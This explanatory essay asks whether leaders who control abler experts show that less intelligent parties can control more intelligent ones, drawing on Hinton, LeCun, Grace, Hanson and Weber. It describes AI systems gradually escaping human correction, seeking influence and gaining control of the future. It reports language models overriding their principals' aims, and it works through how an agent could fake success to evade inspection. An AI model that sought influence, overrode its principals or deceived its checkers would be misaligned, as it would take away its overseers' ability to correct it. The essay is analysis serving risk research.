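# Whether governments and firms that control experts are less capable than those experts

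## The claim, the counterexamples and the objection

People who study risks from artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether a less intelligent party can control a more intelligent one. Much of the dispute starts from a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. In May 2023, just after he left Google, Hinton said he was not optimistic because he did not know "any examples of more intelligent things being controlled by less intelligent things" (Royle, 2023, *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*). Sceptics answer that politicians and managers direct experts cleverer than themselves every day. Others object that politicians act through governments and managers through firms, and that a government or a firm is more capable than any single expert it employs.

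The question bears on what researchers call loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of general-purpose AI, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems begin to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree about how likely these scenarios are.

### Hinton's remark and the argument behind it

Hinton has made the remark with varying strength. In 2023 he spoke of "very few examples" to Jake Tapper of CNN, in an interview that the television station KTVZ also covered. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that by August 2025 he allowed exactly one, a baby who controls its mother, and called it "the only model we have". He told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*,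 that the baby manages this because the mother cannot bear the sound of crying, her hormones reward her for looking after the child, and she cares about it. In 2026 he asked the journalist Alex Kantrowitz how many cases he knew in which "a much smarter thing is controlled by a much less smart thing", and the answer, which *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* also records, was "Zero".

The word "much" matters. Hinton has asked people to imagine an AI as far above them as they are above a frog, and no gap between a politician and her staff is that large. A human counterexample is therefore direct evidence against the general remark, but only indirect evidence against the version about very large gaps.

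The remark supports an argument based on the position of humans among the animals. When people and gorillas want the same land, people get it. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), a wiki page by Katja Grace and others, sets out the argument: humans dominate other species mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities; if another "species" with superior abilities appears, humans will lose control over the future; and AI will be that species. The AI researcher Richard Ngo gives a more guarded version in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). He argues that there is a significant chance that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that these AIs will autonomously pursue large-scale goals, that the goals will conflict with human ones, and that the AIs will therefore gain control of humanity's future. In his account, people hold their position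 because they do certain things well, such as coordinating complex societies and deploying advanced technology, and AIs will eventually do those things better. Someone might accept that AIs will do them better and still reply that the AIs could go on taking orders. Hinton's remark answers that reply, because if less intelligent things hardly ever control more intelligent ones, humanity has almost no precedent for staying in charge.

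### A minister and her advisers

People usually dispute the remark by citing a precedent, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, among others, has looked for one in the staff of political and business leaders. For example, a minister responsible for drug policy may have trained as a lawyer, while her scientific advisers are pharmacologists and psychiatrists. They know far more than she does about how drugs affect the brain, and several would outscore her on any test of reasoning. She asks them how harmful cannabis is, then weighs their answer against the opinion of the police, the cost of enforcement and the mood of the voters, and she may well decide against them. She can also dismiss an adviser who becomes a nuisance.

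In October 2009, for example, Britain's Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed David Nutt as chair of the government's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. Nutt, who headed a psychopharmacology unit at the University of Bristol, had said in a lecture at King's College London that the risk of psychotic illness from smoking cannabis was "relatively small". Johnson said he had "lost confidence" in Nutt's advice (Corbyn, 2009, *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary*), but he did not claim to know more pharmacology. He wrote in a letter that Nutt had to go "because he cannot be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy" (quoted in Times Higher Education, *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal*).

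In such a case, the minister decides the policy and can end the appointment, but she does not decide what the advisers find. Under the UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010), which appeared a few months later, independent advisers should respect the government's democratic mandate to decide on a wide range of grounds, of which science is only one. They remain free to publish their research and speak to the press, and a minister inclined to reject a committee's advice should normally meet its chair first.

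### Terms

Hinton speaks of intelligence, but the argument about ministers and states is easier to follow in terms of *capability*, meaning how well a party can achieve its aims across many tasks. This is close to the computer scientist Shane Legg's well-known definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In the discussion below his report, Ngo notes that on a naive reading of Legg's definition, a physically stronger agent would count as more intelligent, so he restricts it to cognitive tasks. Capability also needs a careful definition, because it can cover only knowledge and reasoning (the narrow sense) or also include resources and force, such as money, staff, buildings and police (the broad sense). A pharmacologist may be more capable than a minister in the narrow sense but far less capable than the ministry in the broad sense.

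*Control* means being able to decide what another party does, and to stop or correct it when it acts otherwise. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, cite similar definitions from the military (a commander's authority over part of what subordinate organisations do) and management (the process by which managers ensure that their subordinates carry out the intended strategy). They prefer a wider sense, the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, under which a party can be in control without directing anybody. The narrower sense fits the minister's case, because the question is about her control over other people.

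Control in this sense requires more than formal authority. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people expected to intervene for safety need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable way to stop the activity. A minister who signs a plan she cannot evaluate has authority over the people who wrote it, but may be unable to correct them.

The *controlling party* is the leader who exercises control, or the institution behind that leader. An *institution* is a lasting organisation, such as a state, ministry, army or firm, with offices, rules, records and means of enforcement. When a minister resigns, her successor immediately takes over the files, staff and legal powers. Chin and colleagues allow the controlling party to be a person, a company or a government, and note that it can contain smaller parties with goals of their own. A minister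 is part of a ministry, which is part of a state, so any of the three could be the controlling party.

*Pooling* means combining many people's information, labour or force to serve one aim. A ministry pools information when it combines hospital admissions, police seizures and survey answers into one estimate of a drug's harm. Pooling also matters to the argument from human dominance. AI Impacts lists as a counterargument the possibility that humans dominate other animals because they communicate and store information through culture and artefacts, rather than because of individual cognitive ability. *Coercive power* is the ability to punish, confine, dismiss or cut off resources. Johnson used a mild form of it when he dismissed Nutt.

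Economists call a party that delegates a task the *principal* and the party that carries it out the *agent*. The minister is a principal and her advisers are agents, but she is also an agent because she answers to Parliament. UK Parliament's *Home Secretary responds to MPs on sacking of Professor Nutt* (2009) records that the House of Commons science committee asked Johnson for the background to Nutt's dismissal and published his reply. Delegation puts the principal at a disadvantage when the agent knows things the principal cannot see. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, describes *agency rents* as the extra that agents can earn when neither the principal nor rival agents can see everything they know and do. If a consultant bills the ministry for ten days' work but needed only six, and nobody there can tell, his pay for the other four is an agency rent. Carlier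 and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, say this problem resembles AI alignment, since both require getting an agent to try to do what the principal wants.

### The objection

With these terms, the objection to the minister as a counterexample runs as follows.

1. The minister controls her advisers by acting through a state, which supplies the laws, money and staff that give her orders effect.
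2. The state pools the information, labour and force of a great many people.
3. Because it pools them, the state is more capable than any single adviser.
4. The controlling party is therefore more capable than the party under its control, and the case does not show the less capable controlling the more capable.

The objection is that the state, not the minister alone, controls the adviser, even though the adviser is cleverer than the minister. The same reasoning applies to a general and a weapons scientist, where the army has control, and to a manager and an engineer, where the firm does. If the objection holds, Hinton's critics lose one kind of counterexample, but his remark remains unproven.

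"Capability" in premise 3 can be read in either sense. If it includes resources and force, hardly anyone would deny the premise. But Hinton spoke of intelligence, so defending him by pointing to the state's police and budget changes the subject to power. To defend his claim about intelligence, the objector has to make the stronger claim that the state also surpasses the adviser in knowledge and reasoning.

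### How the answer depends on the parties

The conclusion about the minister depends on the *unit of comparison*, meaning what one counts as a single party. The unit can be a person, an institution, all of humanity, one AI system or all its copies.

Suppose the parties are two individuals, the minister and one pharmacologist. The pharmacologist knows more about drugs and reasons better about evidence than she does. The ranking across many tasks is less clear, because she may be the better negotiator or judge of people, but we can grant that he is more capable in knowledge and reasoning. Then a less capable person directs a more capable one, and Hinton's critics have their example. But the comparison leaves out the means by which she directs him. When she loses office, she can no longer dismiss him, even though she is as clever as before.

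If the pharmacologist is compared with the state instead of with her, he faces an organisation that can consult others in his field, pay for its own trials and appoint a successor. The state also has scientists on its permanent staff. Most British ministries have a chief scientific adviser who, according to the UK government's *Guidance for government Chief Scientific Advisers and their officials*, independently challenges the department on its use of evidence. The state is more capable than the pharmacologist if resources and force are counted. It is also more capable in knowledge and reasoning alone, provided that it can use what its other experts know. On this comparison the more capable party controls the less capable one, so the case gives no reason to doubt Hinton's claim.

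A state can also be compared with all its experts at once, including its pharmacologists, engineers, statisticians, physicians and weapons designers. If they count as part of the state, then it is controlling a part of itself, and much of its capability is theirs. If they don't, the comparison is with what the state can still do without them, through its ministers, clerks, tax collectors and police officers. These people may well fall short of the experts in knowledge and reasoning. Once money and force are included, either side could be more capable, so a less capable party might again be controlling a more capable one. British ministers faced a mild version of this situation after they dismissed Nutt. The British Ecological Society's *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government* recounts that leading scientists, including the president of the Royal Society, put pressure on the government,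 and the principles of 2010 followed.

Five points remain in dispute. The first is whether pooling lets a group achieve more than its best member would alone. The second is how much an institution can still do once its experts no longer count as part of it. The third is what happens when experts who usually face the state one by one unite against it. The fourth is who controls the institution. Bowkis (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, agrees that states and large firms surpass any individual, and takes people's limited control over them as itself a counterexample to Hinton. The fifth is how the comparison applies to AI. Humanity might resemble the minister, the state, or an institution without its experts. The copies of one AI system, which Hinton notes can share what each of them learns, might resemble a single adviser or the whole body of experts.

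## The view that leaders control people more able than themselves

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, sees nothing unusual in less intelligent people controlling more intelligent ones. In *Meta’s Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, Harrison Dupré quotes a Twitter post that LeCun wrote while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He wrote that political, business and military leaders have staff and advisers who are "often smarter individually or collectively". He asked why, then, people should feel threatened by being in charge of machines that are smarter than them.

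### LeCun's argument

LeCun's use of the word "collectively" already rules out one form of the objection, that a minister controls each adviser only because she has all the others on her side. He holds that she still makes the decisions even if the staff as a whole can out-think her. He is comparing one leader with a whole body of experts, and only in knowledge and reasoning, not in money or force.

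In his view, politicians can control staff smarter than themselves because most of the staff don't want to take the politician's place. In a later post, reported in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he wrote that even among humans the smartest do not dominate the others, and that the drive to dominate has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence". He argued that chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have this drive because they live in hierarchies, while orangutans, which are clever but not social, lack it. He expects developers to build AI that resembles a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member", and humans to go on setting the agenda.

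Some readers objected to LeCun's claim that evolution had "hardwired" people for dominance or submission. According to Harrison Dupré, he replied that human societies have hierarchies but that he did not believe in any natural hierarchy. The precedent he cites holds without the claim about evolution, since it requires only that some people give orders to cleverer people who carry them out.

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says there is "no question" in his mind that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, so his case does not rest on doubts about how far AI will advance. At a summit in India in February 2026, he again compared AI to staff, saying that everyone will manage a staff of intelligent machines that "might be smarter than us" (transcript in Digital Watch, *Fireside Conversation*, 2026). He added that politicians and academics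 try to attract people smarter than themselves because such people make them more productive, and that graduate students teach their professor more than the professor teaches them. He also said that intelligence is not a single quantity, and that machines already surpass people at a growing number of narrow tasks.

If leaders do control people more able than themselves, then a gap in intelligence does not by itself determine who is in control. But the argument also relies on a promise that developers can give an AI the motives of a contented staff member, and leaders' control of abler people is no evidence for that. A minister chooses her advisers, rather than designing them, from among people who mostly want a salary, a career and some influence on policy, and she can read their motives fairly well because she shares many of them. LeCun does not explain in his posts how developers would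 produce such motives in a machine or check that they had succeeded.

### What test scores show about leaders

LeCun gives no figures for his claim that staff are often smarter than their leaders. Some of the best evidence comes from Sweden, where for decades the armed forces tested nearly every young man, usually at eighteen. The written part of the test covered reasoning, verbal comprehension, spatial ability and technical understanding. It was scored from 1 to 9, with the middle fifth of men scoring 5 and the top 4 per cent scoring 9. One point is about half a standard deviation, or seven to eight IQ points.

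In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) matched these scores to the records of everyone who stood for municipal or national office. Across six elections from 1991 to 2010, the average man in the population scored 5.1. Men who stood for a municipal council and lost averaged 5.6, councillors 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7. Swedish politicians are therefore clearly brighter on average than the people they govern, and the difference grows with rank. The gap between councillors and their siblings is 70 per cent as large as the gap between councillors and the population, so family background explains only a small part of the difference.

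Politicians do less well than members of the professions that supply governments with experts. The averages below, from the same study, are for men working in 2011. The leadership score comes from an interview in which an army psychologist rated each man's social maturity, energy, intensity and emotional stability.

| Group | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
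| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

At eighteen, doctors scored on average one point higher than members of parliament, and economists scored 0.6 of a point higher. These gaps support LeCun's view, but they are small, so many members of parliament must have outscored many doctors.

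Power does not closely follow cognitive scores within politics either. Dal Bó and colleagues note that Swedes commonly regard the mayor of even a mid-sized municipality as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament. Municipalities run schools and elderly care and employ a fifth of the country's workforce. Yet mayors have slightly lower cognitive scores than members of parliament.

The leadership column complicates the claim that the staff are "smarter", if that means more capable. Politicians and chief executives outscore the academics on leadership by about as much as the academics outscore them on the written test. Ministers who negotiate or judge people better than their advisers are therefore probably not rare, and LeCun's examples are strongest if intelligence means what the written test measures.

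A larger study of business leaders, *Are CEOs born leaders?* by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, used results from the same army tests for 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some time between 2004 and 2010. The median head of a large company (one with assets of at least 10 billion kronor, or about 1.3 billion dollars) scored higher than 83 per cent of men on the cognitive test. Fewer than a fifth of these executives were in the top 5 per cent. On average, they scored slightly below doctors, lawyers and engineers, but not below finance professionals.

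Such an executive can easily end up with cleverer subordinates. If 17 per cent of men outscore him and he picks ten men at random, there is about an 84 per cent chance that at least one of them outscores him. A company that hires engineers and lawyers for their ability will find such people much more often than random picking would. LeCun's "often" is therefore justified for individuals in any large organisation. Neither Swedish study measures what a staff can do collectively.

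The heads of large companies stand out more in personality than in reasoning. The median head scored higher than 92 per cent of men on the psychologists' personality rating and was taller than 74 per cent. Adams and colleagues combined the traits into one score, weighting each by their estimate of how much it adds to a man's chance of becoming a chief executive. Personality received a weight of 58 per cent, cognitive ability 31 per cent and height 12 per cent. They estimated that a centimetre of height was worth about 0.9 IQ points. Even on the combined score, 5 per cent of men, more than 60,000, did better than the median head of a large company.

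These men may not have wanted the job, as LeCun's account of staff members would predict. Science Norway reports that Knüpfer and his colleagues consider a similar explanation, that many of the cleverest people may think the pressure and uncertainty of running a company are not worth the pay. But the study's figures suggest that this is only part of the answer. A third of the men with better combined scores had gone into management, and 3,610 of them were running smaller companies. For every head of a large company there were more than a hundred men with better scores in lower management jobs. It is hard to believe that so many people who chose management did not want the top job. More of them probably wanted it, did not get it, and went on working for whoever did.

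The Swedish figures are a limited test of LeCun's premise. They cover only men, in one well-run country, and they compare occupations rather than particular leaders with their own advisers. A minister might choose doctors well above their profession's average, which would widen the gap, or she might prefer loyal ones. The men also took the tests before any professional training, so the scores leave out what an adviser has since learned and the minister has not, such as pharmacology. If knowledge counts as well as reasoning, an adviser's lead within his own field is much larger than the gap in these scores.

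### How much power intelligence buys

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that leaders who are less clever than the people they control, like the minister with her advisers, are closer to the rule than the exception. The essay lists gaps in the argument that advanced AI threatens human existence, including the assumption that an advantage in intelligence eventually outweighs every other advantage. Grace points out that money, social standing, allies and a reputation for honesty also help people gain power, and that an AI might begin with none of them.

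Grace's evidence from human life is informal but varied. People with an IQ of 130 seem to earn very roughly 6,000 to 18,500 dollars a year more than people of average IQ, a useful advantage but far from enough to let them dominate the world. Elected representatives are somewhat cleverer than their voters, as the Swedish data also show. Mensa, a society for people with very high test scores, is not a major force in the world. Grace also observes that people who become rich or famous through cleverness have often done so by displaying it, as writers and comedians do. Scientists and engineers, who use their cleverness to make choices about the world, become rich less often, though one might expect the reverse if intelligence were so useful for strategy.

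Swedish pay data support the same conclusion. Adams and colleagues found that the heads of large companies earned about twelve times as much as men outside the top jobs and professions. When they adjusted for cognitive ability, personality and height, the ratio fell only to 9.7. The traits measured by the army's tests therefore do not explain most of the gap.

Grace doubts that humans are all about equally intelligent, which would be an objection to using comparisons among them to judge what a large difference would do. She uses chess as an example. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other, about 2,000 points separate the best human players from the worst. She roughly estimates that perhaps 400 to 2,800 points separate an amateur from a program that moves at random, so the human range is a large part of the whole scale. The history of chess programs fits this.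 They reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not play at the level of a world champion until 1997.

This is a fair answer to the claim that people barely differ in ability, at least in chess. It doesn't answer Hinton's frog comparison, because no human career shows what an advantage that large would bring. Earnings are also a poor measure of control, since a surgeon may earn more than the health minister and have no say over health policy.

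Grace also gives non-human examples, such as elephants, which are much cleverer than gnats but do not rule them. This example seems weaker, because elephants want almost nothing from gnats. When people have wanted something from elephants, such as ivory or labour, they have usually taken it, although Grace attributes that power mainly to the knowledge people share and accumulate rather than to individual intellect.

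Grace's most useful contribution may be to distinguish two claims that are easily confused. Suppose Charlotte has more control than David today, counting everything that gives her control. Her lead will plausibly grow, because people can use power to gain more of it. Suppose instead that Charlotte is only cleverer, while David has more money, allies and authority. The claim that she will overtake him is much stronger, and Grace knows of no good reason to believe it in general. The minister is in David's position, and so is humanity when it first builds an AI more intelligent than itself.

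### Hanson's argument from the economics of delegation

Robin Hanson relies on the economic theory of principals and agents, whereas LeCun and Grace rely on examples. He wrote *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* in reply to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had described how humans might gradually lose control of AI. In Christiano's scenario, people hand more and more work to AI systems that pursue easily measured goals, such as profit or a low number of reported crimes, and these goals slowly diverge from what people want. Some of the systems also seek influence for its own sake, and eventually humans can no longer correct them.

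Hanson reads this as a prediction that more capable agents will take so much more from their principals that the principals end up catastrophically worse off than before. He finds no support for this in the many thousands of papers on delegation. Economists have found that delegation becomes harder when the principal cannot see what the agent knows or does, when results are an unreliable sign of effort, when the parties are impatient or averse to risk, when an agent is hard to replace, and when agents can easily coordinate. They have not found that it becomes harder when agents are smarter, other things being equal. Most of their models assume agents who reason perfectly, and still predict only modest losses.

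Hanson expects that as agents become more capable, both the value they produce and the losses from delegation will grow roughly in proportion. He imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs ministers to manage the kingdom and understands far less than any of them. He writes that it is "far from obvious" that the child does worse on average with more capable ministers, and he suspects the opposite.

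Economists distinguish two problems with delegation, hidden information and hidden action. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates both. Hidden information means that the agent knows something relevant before the deal that the principal does not, as the seller of a used car knows whether it is defective. Hidden action means that the principal cannot watch what the agent does afterwards. In the paper's example, a mine owner sees how much gold comes up but not how hard the miner digs. If the owner pays a fixed wage, the miner has no reason to work hard. A bonus for finding gold can solve the problem, but it costs the owner money.

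### A worked example

The price is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a minister hires a consultant for a project that succeeds with probability 0.8 if he makes an effort and 0.4 if he doesn't. The effort costs him the equivalent of 10 units of money. The minister sees only whether the project succeeds, and she cannot make him pay her, so his pay can never be less than zero. Both care only about average gains, and he has no better offer elsewhere.

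If she could observe his effort, she would pay him 10 for making it, and he would gain nothing beyond his cost. Since she can't, she offers a bonus *b* if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. With effort he can expect 0.8*b* − 10. Without effort he can expect 0.4*b*. He will make the effort only if

0.8*b* − 10 ≥ 0.4*b*, which means *b* ≥ 25.

The smallest bonus that gets the consultant to make an effort is 25. He receives it with probability 0.8, so his expected pay is 20. Subtracting the 10 that his effort costs him leaves an agency rent of 10. He gets this rent because a consultant who makes no effort sometimes succeeds by luck, so the bonus has to be large enough to make effort more attractive than relying on luck. Competition from other consultants would not remove the rent. A rival might offer to do the job for a bonus of 15, but the minister should turn him down, because with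 that bonus the rival would do better by not trying.

Hidden action can also stop worthwhile work from being done. Effort raises the chance of success by 0.4 and costs 10, so it is worth making whenever success is worth more than 25. But the minister has to pay 20 for it, so she will pay only if success is worth more than 50 to her. If it is worth between 25 and 50, she pays nothing and accepts the lower chance of success.

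If the minister could fine the consultant, she could pay him 15 for success and charge him 10 for failure. His expected pay would then be 10 with effort and zero without it, so the rent would disappear. Coercive power therefore makes delegation cheaper in this model, even though the minister learns nothing new about what the consultant does.

The consultant's intelligence does not enter the calculation. He only needs to be able to compare two numbers, and making him a genius would not raise the bonus. If ability changes the probabilities, its effect depends on which ones change. Suppose success is worth 300 to the minister. With the original consultant, she expects 0.8 × 300 − 20 = 220. An abler one might succeed with probability 0.9 if he tries and 0.6 if he doesn't. The bonus then has to be about 33, and his rent doubles to 20, but the minister's expected gain also rises, to 240. This is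 the pattern Hanson has in mind, in which the agent and the principal both get more.

Other numbers reverse the result. If a consultant's talent raises only his chance of success without effort, from 0.4 to 0.7, the bonus needed to make him try rises to 100. The minister does better to pay no bonus and accept that he won't try, which gives her 210, compared with 220 from a less able consultant. In the model, ability matters through its effect on what agents can do and what the principal can infer from the result, so the model does not show that abler agents are harmless.

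The calculation also assumes that a court, or something like it, enforces the contract, and that the minister knows every action open to the consultant. Enforcement lets the consultant trust the minister to pay the bonus, and lets her trust him to hand over a successful project, worth 300 to her, instead of keeping it and forgoing his 25. But suppose he finds a way she doesn't know about to fake a success at a cost of 1. He then collects the bonus for certain and gains 24, compared with 10 from honest work, and she pays 25 for nothing. If she had thought of this, she could have checked the result more carefully or written a different contract. A consultant who is much cleverer than the minister is more likely to find such an option, and she is less likely to have foreseen it.

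### The replies, and Hanson's answer

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, argued that economists find modest losses from delegation because they mostly study it where strong institutions punish the worst abuses. He said that agents betray their principals completely when they can get away with it, and listed child monarchs whose own protectors had deposed them. In his view, Hanson's conclusion depends entirely on institutions or rivals keeping AI agents in check. The economics of delegation assumes, rather than shows, that they could detect and punish abuses by a very capable AI.

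Armstrong's reply narrows Hanson's conclusion without refuting it. The theory fits ministers, consultants and chief executives well, who work under courts and police. But it then explains a leader's control of abler people by the enforcement behind the leader, which is close to the objection to LeCun. Hanson's twelve-year-old can safely hire the cleverest treasurer in the kingdom if the guards obey the crown, but a bonus for good results will not protect the child from a treasurer who commands the guards.

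Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, who examined the exchange in 2020, gave enforcement less weight. They thought contracts with AI systems could hold as long as the systems were about as smart as people, or if other powerful AIs enforced them. They also thought people would stop using AIs after finding that they could not hold them to an agreement. This assumes that people would notice in time and that competitors would not press them to continue.

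Their main criticism was that the theory hardly ever includes a principal who reasons less well than the agent. After an extensive search and conversations with several specialists in contract theory, they found only two papers with such a principal. Economists have had little reason to write more. When they give the parties unequal powers of reasoning, they are usually interested in the opposite case, such as a firm that exploits its customers' mistakes. So the lack of a finding that smarter agents cause more trouble is weaker evidence than it seems, because both sides reason perfectly in most of the models, which therefore cannot show the effect of a gap in intelligence.

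They also described the models as brittle, because a small change in the assumptions can greatly change the result, as in the example of the consultant. They expected little from models in which the principal overlooks one of the agent's options. In one such paper, an employee can improve his short-term results at the expense of the firm's future. The employer does not know this is possible and suffers for it. This result follows almost directly from the assumption, and nobody can use such a model to estimate how likely people are to overlook a dangerous option.

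When Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano about his scenario, he denied that it required unusually large rents. He said AI systems could collect ordinary rents and over time use them to gain more influence over the future than humans have. Principal-agent theory measures how much an agent earns from the job but not what he does with it later. In Carlier and Davidson's example, an employee spends his wages on a gun and shoots his employer, and that loss does not count as an agency rent. Similarly, a consultant who earns a rent of 10 on each of a thousand contracts has 10,000 to spend, and the model does not distinguish between spending it on a house and spending it on unseating the minister.

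Hanson was not persuaded. He said that the burden of argument lies with those who say AI will be radically different from the cases economists have studied, though he had never claimed that the literature proved Christiano wrong. One could object to any theory in any field that it rests on unproven assumptions, he said, and under *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* he called such replies "generic excuses" for ignoring a literature. He added that real principals overlook things all the time, so if economists' models left out something important by ignoring this, others would have had every opportunity to fill the gap. In his view, his critics should therefore either argue that AI will surprise people on a quite different scale or build the models they say are missing.

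Carlier and Davidson partly agreed. The more dramatic stories about AI assume that people will overlook far more than they ordinarily do, and Carlier and Davidson accepted that this break with experience counts against those stories. But they added that it follows fairly naturally if a very large gap in intelligence opens suddenly. Here the two sides disagree less about economics than about how large the gap will be and how fast it will appear. Hanson has the better argument about the gaps that exist among people, but his appeal to the literature carries little weight for much larger gaps, which almost nobody in it has studied.

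More recent work has applied the theory to AI, but it has not included the kind of principal missing from earlier research. A comment under Hanson's post describes a 2023 experiment in which Phelps and Ranson had two early language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, act as agents in a simple online shopping task. Both sometimes overrode the aims of the person they were shopping for. GPT-3.5, the weaker model, adjusted its behaviour more to what the principal could see, while GPT-4 behaved more rigidly, so the result does not suggest a simple link between ability and disloyalty.

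Rauba and colleagues consider an AI agent that supervises other AI agents by dividing a task among them and combining their answers. The supervisor does not see everything the other agents have read, and it often cannot see the reasoning behind their answers. If the agents' goals also differ from the supervisor's, the authors expect the usual losses from delegation and recommend the usual remedies, such as better monitoring, tests that screen out unsuitable agents, and rewards that depend on results. The supervisor lacks some of the agents' information, but the set-up does not assume that it reasons less well than they do.

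One detail in their account suggests how intelligence could enter the theory. They note that people can read the internal numbers of a neural network but find it very hard to work out what the numbers do, so the information might as well be hidden. Carlier and Davidson similarly said that rents should rise if more intelligent agents are harder to monitor, although competition among many copies of an AI could push rents down again. Hanson is right that economists attribute agency problems to hidden information and hidden action rather than to clever agents, but how much is hidden from a principal depends partly on how much she can understand. A twelve-year-old king may look at the treasury's accounts and still not see that his treasurer is robbing him, unless someone at court can interpret them for him.

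## The view that the institution is the more capable party

The twelve-year-old king needs someone at court who can read the treasury's accounts for him. People who object to LeCun's precedent think that every leader of more capable people depends on such help, and that a modern state or firm supplies a lot of it. The institution pools information, personnel and coercive power, and each makes up for something the leader does not understand.

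In *Bureaucracy*, the German sociologist Max Weber described many of the mechanisms early in the twentieth century. His account is useful because he did not think leaders had an easy time. He compared a political master facing trained officials to a "dilettante" facing an "expert", whether the master was a monarch, an elected president, a parliament or a whole people.

### Information

A minister who cannot judge a claim about pharmacology can often find out whether the person making it has been right before. The ministry's records show what an adviser predicted three years ago and what happened afterwards, so she can see that a prediction failed without knowing why. Records also outlast the people who made them, so a new minister can use them to check a long-serving adviser. Equipment can hold knowledge too. Grace points out that whoever owns a factory benefits from the thinking of the people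 who built it, even if some of that thinking exists only in the factory.

Some failures are obvious without any records. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson imagines a taxi firm that hires an AI to schedule its cars. If the AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. The manager would not have to understand the scheduling to see that passengers were stranded. The same check works badly for advice about whether a drug causes psychosis twenty years later.

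When results are slow to appear or hard to interpret, rival advisers can help. If one pharmacologist plays down a risk, another may contradict him, and the minister learns from the disagreement where to ask questions. Weber thought outside information could matter more than a ruler's formal authority. An absolute monarch learns about the administration only from his own officials, so he is in a sense more powerless against them than any other ruler. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. A constitutional king could control his experts better, because outsiders criticised the administration in public. Parliaments seek knowledge from their own experts, from interest groups and through inquiries. Weber observed that officials resist this because an ill-informed parliament suits them.

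Rivalry alone is not enough, however. The Russian tsar's ministries intrigued against each other constantly and sent one another long memoranda. Weber thought the tsar, as an amateur, was helpless against these memoranda. He had rival opinions but no good way to judge them. A minister in the same position also needs a clinical trial, an audit, a panel that neither side has chosen, or some other way to settle disputes she cannot follow.

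Inspection is one such way, and the earlier example of the consultant shows how much of it a ministry needs. He could gain 10 from honest work or 24 from faking a success, which brought in a bonus of 25 at a cost of 1. Suppose the ministry inspects a random share *p* of finished projects and pays nothing for a fake. Faking then earns him 25(1 − *p*) − 1 on average, which is no better than honest work once *p* reaches 56 per cent. If he also expects to gain 50 from future contracts, and will lose them if an inspector catches him, honest work is worth 60 to him and faking is worth 75(1 − *p*) − 1 on average. Inspecting about 19 per cent of projects is then enough.

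This calculation depends on the inspector's understanding, not the minister's. If the inspector recognises only half of the fakes he looks at, the ministry has to inspect about 37 per cent of projects to deter the consultant. If he recognises one in ten, even inspecting every project will not be enough. A leader can therefore control an expert whose work she does not understand, provided that somebody in the institution understands it well enough to check it.

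### Personnel

Large organisations divide their work so finely that few of their experts can do much alone. Weber called the individual official "a single cog in an ever-moving mechanism", which normally only those at the top can start or stop. A pharmacologist who advises on cannabis does not draft the regulations, command the police or pay anybody's salary. He may understand his part of the work far better than the minister does, but he needs many other people to turn his knowledge into policy, and they take instructions from her.

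The division of labour also lets the institution do more kinds of work than any of its members can. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a preliminary survey, cites the example of a hospital, which can treat many more kinds of illness than any one person working there. Its manager may be unable to treat any of them, but she needs to know who can and whether the patients recover.

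The possibility of being replaced limits what an expert can demand. Suppose the country's best pharmacologist answers nine difficult questions in ten correctly and the next best answers eight. If the best one refuses to cooperate, the state can use the next best and lose only one correct answer for every ten questions. The best one's bargaining power depends on his lead over the person who would replace him, which may be small even if his lead over the minister is very large. Weber likewise noted that a monarch always had officials waiting for promotion who could take an inconvenient colleague's place.

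Weber argued that experts do not necessarily hold power over a state that cannot do without them. He remarked that in societies that relied on slave labour, slaves were at least as indispensable as officials are now, and they did not rule. But he also thought that chaos would follow if officials stopped working, and that a country could not easily improvise replacements for them. A state may be unable to replace all its pharmacologists even if it can replace any one of them.

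### Coercive power

A minister has no physical force of her own, but the law lets her rely on threats that she could never carry out herself. If an adviser takes bribes from a drug company, the police investigate him, a court tries him and a prison holds him, and few of the people involved need to know any pharmacology. *Max Weber on Bureaucracy*, an introduction to an extract from Weber's work, quotes his definition of the state, which is in essence the one body in a territory that successfully claims to be the only rightful user of force.

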